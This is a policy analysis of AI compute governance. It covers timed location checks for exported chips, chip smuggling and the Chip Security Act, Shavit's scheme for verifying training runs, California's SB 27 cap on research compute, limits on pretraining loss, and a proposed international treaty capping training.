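A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, to make sure the right chip answered, and notes the time the round trip took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance.

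If t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. Light moves about a third more slowly through optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. The chip also needs time to sign the number, so it is usually closer than the limit.

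A regulator can check compliance with an export rule without knowing a chip's exact location. Suppose a company has bought chips for a data centre in Singapore. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so a signal from a Singapore server would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back even in a vacuum, and about 20 through fibre. A chip that replies to the server in five milliseconds can't be in Sanya. To find out where the chip is, the regulator would have to combine its distances from several servers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists this among the technical challenges, because each distance is only an estimate.

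A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look closer is harder, though possible if the server estimates distance from the usual delay on the public internet, where signals take indirect routes. A chip 2,000 km away on a direct private line might reply as quickly as an ordinary one at half the distance. Calculating distance as if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light prevents this error, but the server then needs to be near the chips it checks.

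Attackers could also take over a landmark server, or extract a chip's key and put it in a decoy that answers from Singapore while the real chip works in China.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, still rate this kind of check as highly effective and think governments could introduce it in about a year. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into a chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher figure is less than the cost of one training run at the EU's threshold. The check works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect a theft from a warehouse until the stolen chip fails to appear.

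*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers timed checks highly feasible but expects them to take two to four years. It warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, so a treaty might require new chips. The difference is partly due to the opponent, since a check that deters a dishonest reseller may not stop a government with its own chip laboratories.

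### Smuggled chips and faked inspections

By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024. If all of them were H100s in one cluster, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days at the useful speed assumed earlier. But smugglers bring in different chip models and sell them to many buyers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

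Much of the questioning at the Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though some attempts to inspect shipments had been obstructed, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). US prosecutors are investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A working location check could show which chips were still responding from their expected locations, but it would not establish who was responsible for any smuggling.

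The way Nvidia sells its chips makes them hard to track. Some customers buy directly, and others buy from server makers or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they know, or deliberately avoid finding out, that it means to divert the chips. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has a small budget and outdated technology.

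Inspections don't always catch smuggling. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a facility with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Dummy servers can't sign a random number, so a timed check would have exposed them unless the smugglers had also extracted the keys from the real chips.

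Avellar and Grunewald suggest an alternative that needs no new electronics. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Owners already replace some chips because of faults, about nine in every 2,000 each year in one study, so occasional requests would not disrupt them much. Embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot fakes.

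### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have built a rudimentary timing-based location check for the H100. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing its own version, as part of optional software for data centres. It estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Honest owners may want it to keep track of their equipment, but smugglers won't install it, so it can do little against smuggling until it is mandatory.

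The Chip Security Act would create such a requirement. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Companies would have to tell BIS when the mechanism failed to confirm whether a chip had been diverted, or when they found evidence of tampering.

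Facility inspections or company attestations could also satisfy the bill in place of a timed signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The burden and the benefit depend heavily on which mechanism the department chooses. Attestations would place almost no burden on companies, but a dishonest reseller could sign a false one.

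Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" audits would give a smuggler time to prepare if the dates are predictable, and that its deadlines are too long. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism. The committee's version allows a year, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the bill passes. The first criticism is a good one given the Super Micro case, though the department could make the audits unannounced without a change to the bill.

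The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster, who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But Nvidia's location software makes his account plausible, at least for new chips.

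The bill is now part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The final wording may differ from the committee's version.

### Location checks compared with export quotas

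The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, is the best example of a heavier control. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, had quotas.

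The standard quota for a country in the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer didn't count towards the quota, and data centre companies that met security conditions could get larger allowances. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the rule.

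A quota is a crude way to stop smuggling because it restricts honest buyers as much as smugglers. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish company might have been unable to buy chips because other Polish companies had used up the quota. A location check would let the company buy as many chips as it liked and would trigger intervention only if some of them stopped responding from Poland. The quota also did little to prevent a single dangerous training run, since 50,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in 58 days.

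But quotas do some things that location checks cannot. They limit how much compute builds up outside the United States, which was one purpose of the Diffusion Rule. They also help limit remote access. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet still passes every location check, so cloud companies have to catch such rentals by checking their customers. Quotas also don't depend on chips responding, whereas a chip that stops responding to location checks could be in China, in a warehouse or broken.

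The Chip Security Act's sponsors presented it as a way to relax other controls. The original text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), published by Huizenga's office, says that detecting smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. That finding does not require the government to relax any controls.

The defence bill makes the idea of trading blunter controls for location checks look optimistic, because it would impose both. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites a former White House official as saying that the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The government had already dropped the quotas, but it did so before any location requirement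 existed, so the checks were not the reason.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

A chip can stay exactly where it should and still take part in a training run that breaks the law. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might detect this. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) Avital Balwit's proposal for a chip registry, described earlier, relies on his scheme. It works like this:

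1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each data centre chip, starting at the factories that make them.
2. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware records a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy.
3. The developer keeps a training record: the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and complete copies of the model from different stages.
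4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. The developer produces the training record behind each hash. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, software repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results roughly match.
6. The same cluster checks whether the run obeyed the rules, so that inspectors learn the answer without seeing the data or the model.

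The timing in the second step is random so that a developer can't anticipate the copy and swap in a harmless model. Physical inspection matters because Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security. Most such attacks leave visible damage.

Inspectors could use the scheme to check more than total compute, such as whether the training data included code for cyberattacks or how well the finished model does on a test. Like a compute threshold, this evidence could support either a light requirement to report large training runs or a ban on them.

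### How many chips an inspector must check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because a large training run uses so many that a random sample will probably include at least one of them. If a share q of a company's chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors check n chips at random, the probability that none of the checked chips took part is (1 − q)ⁿ. When 5% of the chips took part and inspectors check 60, that probability is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

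The number needed for any probability of success p is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

| Share of chips in the hidden run | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a large stock of chips, the number an inspector must sample to detect a violation depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the total. The same arithmetic applies to Avellar and Grunewald's return requests. If a buyer had sold 5% of its chips to smugglers, asking it to return 60 chosen at random would probably expose the sale.

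A chip that took part provides evidence only if it also saved a snapshot. Shavit assumes that each chip saves snapshots at random times, once every ten days on average, which gives it a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Allowing for this raises the sample needed in the 5% case only from 59 chips to 62.

For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspecting about 770 chips a year, less than 1% of the total, would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. Monitoring the whole world would take more inspections because a hidden run might use a tiny share of all chips. Assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that it would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

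By the same calculation, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would require checking about a tenth as many chips. But that number rises as more chips come into use and as developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a third, inspectors would have to check about three times as many chips to catch someone training it.

### What stands in the way

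The training record is the weakest part of the scheme. Shavit adapted proof of learning, an earlier method for showing that one has trained a particular model. Other researchers then constructed false records that passed that method's tests. Shavit's scheme needs a stronger method, because the developer knows the true record and might be willing to spend more on faking another than the original run cost. He left the problem open.

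One defence is to have the chip log a hash of the developer's data and settings before training starts, which commits the developer to them. The developer can't build a false record around a snapshot that doesn't exist yet. This works for ordinary pre-training, where the data are ready in advance. Shavit notes that it is not obvious how to extend it to forms of reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data. This exception was small in 2023 but is serious now, because so much of a frontier model's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

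Pausing the chips could also be expensive. If a run uses 25,000 chips and each pauses once every ten days to save a snapshot, there are 2,500 pauses a day. If each pause lasts a second and all the other chips have to wait, the run loses 42 minutes a day, or about 3% of its time. On a $100 million run, that is about $3 million. Shavit thinks developers would accept a cost of 1% much more readily than 20%.

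The scheme has other gaps. Scientists use the same chips to model the climate, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips an owner submitted to monitoring. By 2023, there were already hundreds of thousands of older chips without the necessary security features. And once someone has finished training a dangerous model, they can copy it without leaving a trace the scheme could detect.

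### Hardware-enabled guarantees and what exists today

Newer proposals would build more of the checking into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would pair an AI chip with a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check that the chip was following agreed rules, which the parties could update after the sale. Inspectors would depend less on visits and developers' records.

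A strong enough FlexHEG might make location checks unnecessary, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, because governments could trust the chip to follow the rules wherever it was. It would also be the most powerful tool in this section, because a device that can confirm compliance with a compute cap might also be able to enforce one, and a government that controlled the updates could tighten the cap without physical access to the chip.

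The proposals are at very different stages:

| Part | What exists |
| --- | --- |
| Keys that identify each chip | Present in advanced chips |
| Timed location checks | A rudimentary H100 prototype, and Nvidia's optional software |
| A server network for compulsory checks | Plans and cost estimates |
| Firmware that saves model snapshots | Shavit's outline of a design |
| Checks on training records | Research methods, some of which other researchers have fooled |
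| FlexHEG devices | Design papers |

Legislators can therefore require location checks now, but they can't responsibly write a law that depends on checking what a chip computed. Existing frontier AI laws will have to rely on company records and human auditors for some time.

### Security, trust and surveillance

Chipmakers' most obvious worry is that any feature that reports to an outside server gives attackers another way in. A location check can keep this risk small because it needs only a signed reply, not the power to shut the chip down. Advanced chips already have the signing keys, which customers use to confirm that they are running on genuine hardware. Snapshots are riskier because the firmware has to read the model itself, which is what a thief would want. Shavit proposes leaving the copy with the developer and sending out only the hash.

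Foreign customers may trust American chips less if Washington can check on them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing has since denounced the three chip measures now in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has its own reasons to object, but data centre operators in India might share some of the concern. Letting outsiders examine the design would help. Shavit recommends open designs for the security parts of a chip, so that governments that don't trust each other can look for backdoors themselves.

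Dean Ball has argued that controls on American chips encourage other countries to build rival chip industries. This is a strong objection to quotas, which gave countries such as India a reason to look for another supplier even if they meant to follow the rules. It applies less to location checks, because those countries could keep buying American chips. In China's case, the checks would help enforce an existing ban. Smuggled chips meet some of the demand that Chinese chipmakers would otherwise serve, so a check that worked would give those companies more customers, a drawback that supporters of the ban have already accepted.

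Surveillance is a more lasting concern. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks how designers can keep verification hardware from being misused for unnecessarily broad surveillance. Timed signals are fairly harmless because they give only a rough location, with a one-millisecond error in fibre corresponding to 100 km. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version in which the device contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and calculates its own position. It then reports only that it is in a permitted area.

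Security and privacy conflict here, though. Avellar and Grunewald want dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of smuggling, and the closer a server is, the more precisely it can locate a chip. They also want a central registry of chips and owners. A government would learn little about private individuals from a registry of data centre equipment, and Shavit leaves personal computers out of his scheme. Privacy therefore depends on legislators continuing to exclude personal computers, which will get harder if people can train dangerous models on ordinary hardware.

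### The burden of each approach

| | Location checks in the Chip Security Act | AI Diffusion Rule | Shavit's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many companies? | Chipmakers, exporters and foreign owners of advanced American chips | Exporters, and chip buyers in most countries | Chipmakers and owners of large numbers of data centre chips |
| What must they do? | Keep a working check and report failures or tampering | Stay within quotas or qualify for an exception | Run the firmware, keep training records and submit chips for inspection |
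| Permission first? | No new permission, but existing export licences still apply | Yes, for many exports | No, unless the rule being enforced requires it |
| Who sees the information? | The chipmaker or auditor, and BIS when a check fails | BIS | Inspectors see hashes and test results, but not the data or model |
| Who pays? | Mostly chipmakers and owners | Buyers who go without chips, and exporters | Developers, chipmakers and taxpayers |

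The location requirement would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require $12 million of spending from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provides the money. Timed checks would add a few million dollars a year to chipmakers' costs. Regular inspections would cost more, and the data centres that had to host them would bear most of that cost.

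Location checks are a light way to enforce an export ban, but they impose almost no requirements on the developers that frontier AI laws regulate. An American laboratory that trains a dangerous model in Texas on legally bought chips would pass every check. Shavit's scheme would cover that laboratory and exempt start-ups that own few chips. But it would be more intrusive than SB 53 for the companies it covered, because they would have to keep a record of every training run that a sampled chip had worked on, including small ones.

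## California's SB 27: limits on compute for AI research

Lawmakers can use the same compute figures to impose a light reporting duty or to limit what a company does. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of its computing power that a leading developer may use to make AI more capable. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, the same day as AB 1. The bill is meant to slow AI development, which is not the aim of any frontier AI law now in force. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Becker as saying that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it".

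### Whom the bill covers and what it requires

The main duties fall on a "very large frontier developer", a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay. The bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

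The fullest account of the bill comes from Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its provisions would start at different times:

| Start | Provision |
| --- | --- |
| April 1, 2027 | A cap on the share of compute that goes to frontier AI research and development |
| April 1, 2027 | A delay before a company may use a new model in that research |
| July 2027 | Powers for the Office of Emergency Services to set further limits |
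| October 1, 2028 | Independent verification of the companies' reports |

The cap applies to compute used for training, experiments and the AI agents that help with research. It doesn't apply to compute used to serve paying customers, so a company can use as many chips as it likes for that.

The delay, often called a deployment lag, starts when a company last changes a model's parameters. Until it ends, the company may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to improve its training methods. With a three-month lag, a company could start selling access to a model on May 1, the day it was finished, but could not use it to automate frontier research until August. Any further training would restart the delay, so a company that updates its models every month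 would need to keep an unchanged copy for research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this kind of delay a "waiting period".

The cap on compute slows research immediately, because experiments need chips. The lag matters more once AI does most of the research, because without it, each new model could start building its successor on the day it was finished.

Companies would also publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how much AI speeds up their staff's work, and how they divide their compute. The Office of Emergency Services could tighten the compute limits, delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and set a minimum share of compute for reducing risks. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control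 of AI Act*. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the compute limits every quarter. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could allow absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance.

### What the bill leaves blank

The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the lag, and without both numbers nobody can say how restrictive it would be. For a company that spends 66% of its compute on research, a 60% cap would have little effect, while a 20% cap would cut its research compute by more than two-thirds.

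The bill also leaves out a percentage needed to calculate the maximum fine. For each violation and each day, the maximum is $1 million or that percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Anthropic spends about $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure, so $1 million a day would hardly deter it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 0.1 per cent would be $50 million a day.

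The April date is ambitious. The legislature doesn't start work until January 4, and an ordinary California law takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes for it to take effect sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would also have to sign the bill.

### How to measure a share of compute

A training threshold needs one total for each model. A cap on research needs a figure for everything a company's chips do, which is much harder to produce. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could do it:

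1. The company logs every job on its chips. For research, the log gives the owner, type of chip, hours, code and datasets. For a model serving users, it gives the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will later feed into training. The company also keeps the conversation itself, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids this.
2. It converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent number of H100 hours.
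3. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as something other than capabilities work. It picks these at random, giving larger projects a greater chance.
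5. An outside auditor verifies the result.

The third step leaves the most room for argument. Dean and Larsen class a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer overcounting capabilities work to undercounting it. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because a company should be able to move compute into safety research and because selling access to models spreads power and knowledge beyond the company.

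The published sample makes large-scale relabelling risky. If a tenth of the compute in the other projects were really going to capabilities research, 30 random picks would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But somebody would still have to recognise it from the company's own short description.

Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If this means six percentage points, a company reporting 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more research compute than the cap allows. They also warn that a company could rent outside compute that never appears in its logs.

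Some of this accounting already happens. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. But a voluntary snapshot is much easier to produce than a figure that could lead to a daily fine.

### A company that goes from 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures. In the first, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on, for a total of 66%. In the second, the company is under a limit and the total is 20%.

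Suppose the company has chips equal to a million H100s. Over two weeks they provide 336 million chip-hours:

| Use | No limit | With the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic used for training | 66%, or 222 million | 20%, or 67 million |
| Other customer service | 19%, or 64 million | 51%, or 171 million |
| Safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15%, or 50 million | 29%, or 97 million |

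The company does not turn off any chips. It moves about 155 million chip-hours every two weeks out of capabilities research and has 2.7 times as much compute for customers as before. If it can sell the extra capacity, the limit may raise its income in the short run.

The company can also still train very large models. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The company could finish one in four and a half days with 66% of its chips, or in two weeks with 20%. It would have no compute left for experiments during the run, and this would cause most of the slowdown.

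A cap on the share of compute used for research doesn't stop the amount from growing. Kumar and Manning project that the compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. If this company's compute grew at that rate, 20% of it would match the company's original research compute after about ten months. The company would stay roughly ten months behind where it would otherwise have been, unless the state tightened the cap. It could regain its original research compute sooner by buying more chips to serve customers, because every four of those chips would allow it one more for research.

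For the same reason, the cap is easier on a company with many customers than on a laboratory that mainly does research. With few users to serve, the laboratory would have to find some other permitted use for 80% of its computing.

### Support and criticism from the AI Futures Project

Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass. They think it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so for safety research and for national or international agreements. They advised the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors the bill, and Larsen belongs to the same group, so they aren't neutral. Their criticisms are more useful as a result, because they have an incentive to play down the bill's faults.

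They mainly object that models below 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt from both the cap and the lag. They think training methods already improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold could outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow.

That depends on how much larger the older model is. If methods improve ninefold a year, they improve threefold in six months, so a new model just under 10²⁵ FLOP could match a six-month-old model of 3 × 10²⁵. Matching one of 10²⁶ would take a tenfold gain in six months, or a hundredfold in a year, which is above the highest estimate discussed earlier. The exemption therefore looks less damaging for the largest models than Lifland and colleagues suggest. But a company could build a small model that is good only at AI research, and would have a strong reason to try. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

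The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also affects which companies count as very large, because only spending on models above it counts towards the $1 billion. A company might therefore drop out of the category by moving research to smaller models.

The cap would be in force for 18 months before the bill required independent verification of the figures behind it, and the regulator would have no power to audit them itself during that time. Some news reports describe the monthly reports as independently verified, but that would be true only after the first 18 months.

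The unit of measurement is another weak point. The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose two kinds of chip are equally useful for research, but the makers rate one at twice as many operations per second as the other. A company owns the same number of each and gives half its chips to research. If it counts by rated speed, it reports a research share of 33% when it uses the lower-rated chips for research and 67% when it uses the higher-rated ones. A competitor that also gives half its chips to research but owns only one kind would have to report 50%. The state could remove this choice by publishing conversion rates.

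Start-ups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research straight away, and the work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would then get the results, for example through a contract or an acquisition.

The group also fears that the bill will do too little and come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known forecaster, gives May 2027 as his median date for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, a month after the cap would start, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. If these forecasts are right, even a fast legislature has almost no time to act. If such a system is instead several years further off, the state would have slowed the industry early, though it could use the time to learn how to measure compute.

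### How heavy SB 27 is

| | SB 27 |
| --- | --- |
| How many companies? | About five |
| What must they do? | Keep research within a share of compute, wait before using new models in research, and report monthly |
| Permission first? | No licence to train or release a model, but the state could restrict internal use |
| Who sees the information? | The public sees the reports, and independent evaluators check them from October 2028 |
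| Who pays? | The developers, in slower research and detailed records, and taxpayers for a regulator that can set the limits |

Of California's frontier AI rules, SB 27 would cover the fewest companies but restrict them the most. SB 53 lets a company do whatever research it likes as long as it publishes its plans. SB 27 would limit research at five companies every day, whether or not anyone had found a danger in a particular model. Compute rules are usually defended on the grounds that they leave nearly everyone alone, which is true of SB 27, but that defence doesn't address how much the bill would restrict those five companies.

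The limits would also affect customers. They might get cheaper service, because companies would have more chips to serve them with, but they would wait longer for better models. Any medical discoveries that depend on those models would be delayed too, and the harm to people waiting for them would not appear in any company's accounts.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A compute limit does not account for how well a company uses its chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants limits based on the result of training instead. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that developers compare their models' pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards.

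For n tokens of text that the model has not seen before, the loss is:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all n tokens. Perplexity is e to the power L, so limiting L also limits perplexity. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the models typically assigned the right token a probability of about 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

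Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit could take effect soon. Cotra and colleagues at METR found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, compared with 0.022 before. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, instead of the three years it would take at the old rate.

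A loss limit fixes the main problem with the 10²⁵ exemption in SB 27. A developer that finds a better method gets a lower loss from the same compute, so it reaches the limit with less compute. The limit also would not require a list of what every chip was doing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with his company's loss curve and three objections. According to *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, he argued that loss leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, that changes in the training setup or test format can alter the measured loss, and that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

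OpenAI's older models illustrate the first objection:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These figures illustrate Caputo's concern about rules aimed at pretraining.

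Pachocki had already acknowledged that his measure misses advances outside pretraining, and he proposed combining it with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Kaplan offers to share data with OpenAI and others, and he would use several measures, including overall ability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But each takes more work to measure than loss does, and a company has more ways to influence the result.

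The AI Futures Project would welcome a loss limit but prefers other methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite on any text containing a Z. The model could still be extremely capable and comply with the limit. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but not every version of it.

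They worry more that companies could keep inventing better training methods under the limit and save them, then use them all at once when the limit rose or somebody broke it. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the limits itself, so a company that broke them might face nothing worse than embarrassment. SB 27 has a similar problem, because a company could move its chips back to research on the day a cap ended. But it would have found fewer new methods in the meantime, because the experiments that lead to them count towards the cap. Reinforcement learning also counts under Dean and Larsen's definition, so a cap on research compute is the more complete of the two limits.

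### A treaty with caps on training

California can't enforce a compute cap on a laboratory in Shanghai. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by MIRI researchers, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits AI training worldwide. Lifland and colleagues call it Plan S and consider it one possible form of a lasting slowdown.

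The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to report those above 10²² in advance. These are absolute limits, so buying more chips for customers wouldn't raise them. They are also very low. On the earlier assumptions, a run at the ban threshold costs about $1.4 million, and one at the reporting threshold about $14,000. Many universities and small companies would have to report their work, and nobody could train a new model close to the size of today's leading ones. Existing models would remain available.

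To enforce this, governments would track AI chips and monitor clusters larger than about 16 H100s. This threshold is also low, so that a hidden cluster below it could do little. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms, because every improvement weakens a fixed limit.

Under lighter rules, regulators can ignore the last problem for a few years and then adjust the threshold. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence has to work every time, which is why its limits extend to small companies and to ideas. MIRI's proposal uses the same unit as SB 53 but meets almost none of the criteria for a light rule.

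### Do reporting rules lead to control?

Opponents of early AI regulation feared something like this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in 2023 of a coming battle over "computational control", after Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and the data centres that run them. He was attacking licences, but the fear extends easily to reporting requirements. Once a government has defined which companies the law covers, chosen an agency and learned how much compute each company has, it needs only a short amendment to start setting limits.

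California looks like a good example. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest companies. A California Assembly committee analysis called it "a very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it that September. Just over 14 months later, legislators were considering a cap on research compute and, in SB 11, a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the moratorium would be temporary and apply to self-improving AI.

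SB 53 also did some of the preparation for SB 27 by making the Office of Emergency Services the recipient of incident reports. SB 27 would give that office power over the pace of research. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish their compute shares in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them somewhere with stronger penalties. They favor the kind of gradual escalation that Thierer's side fears.

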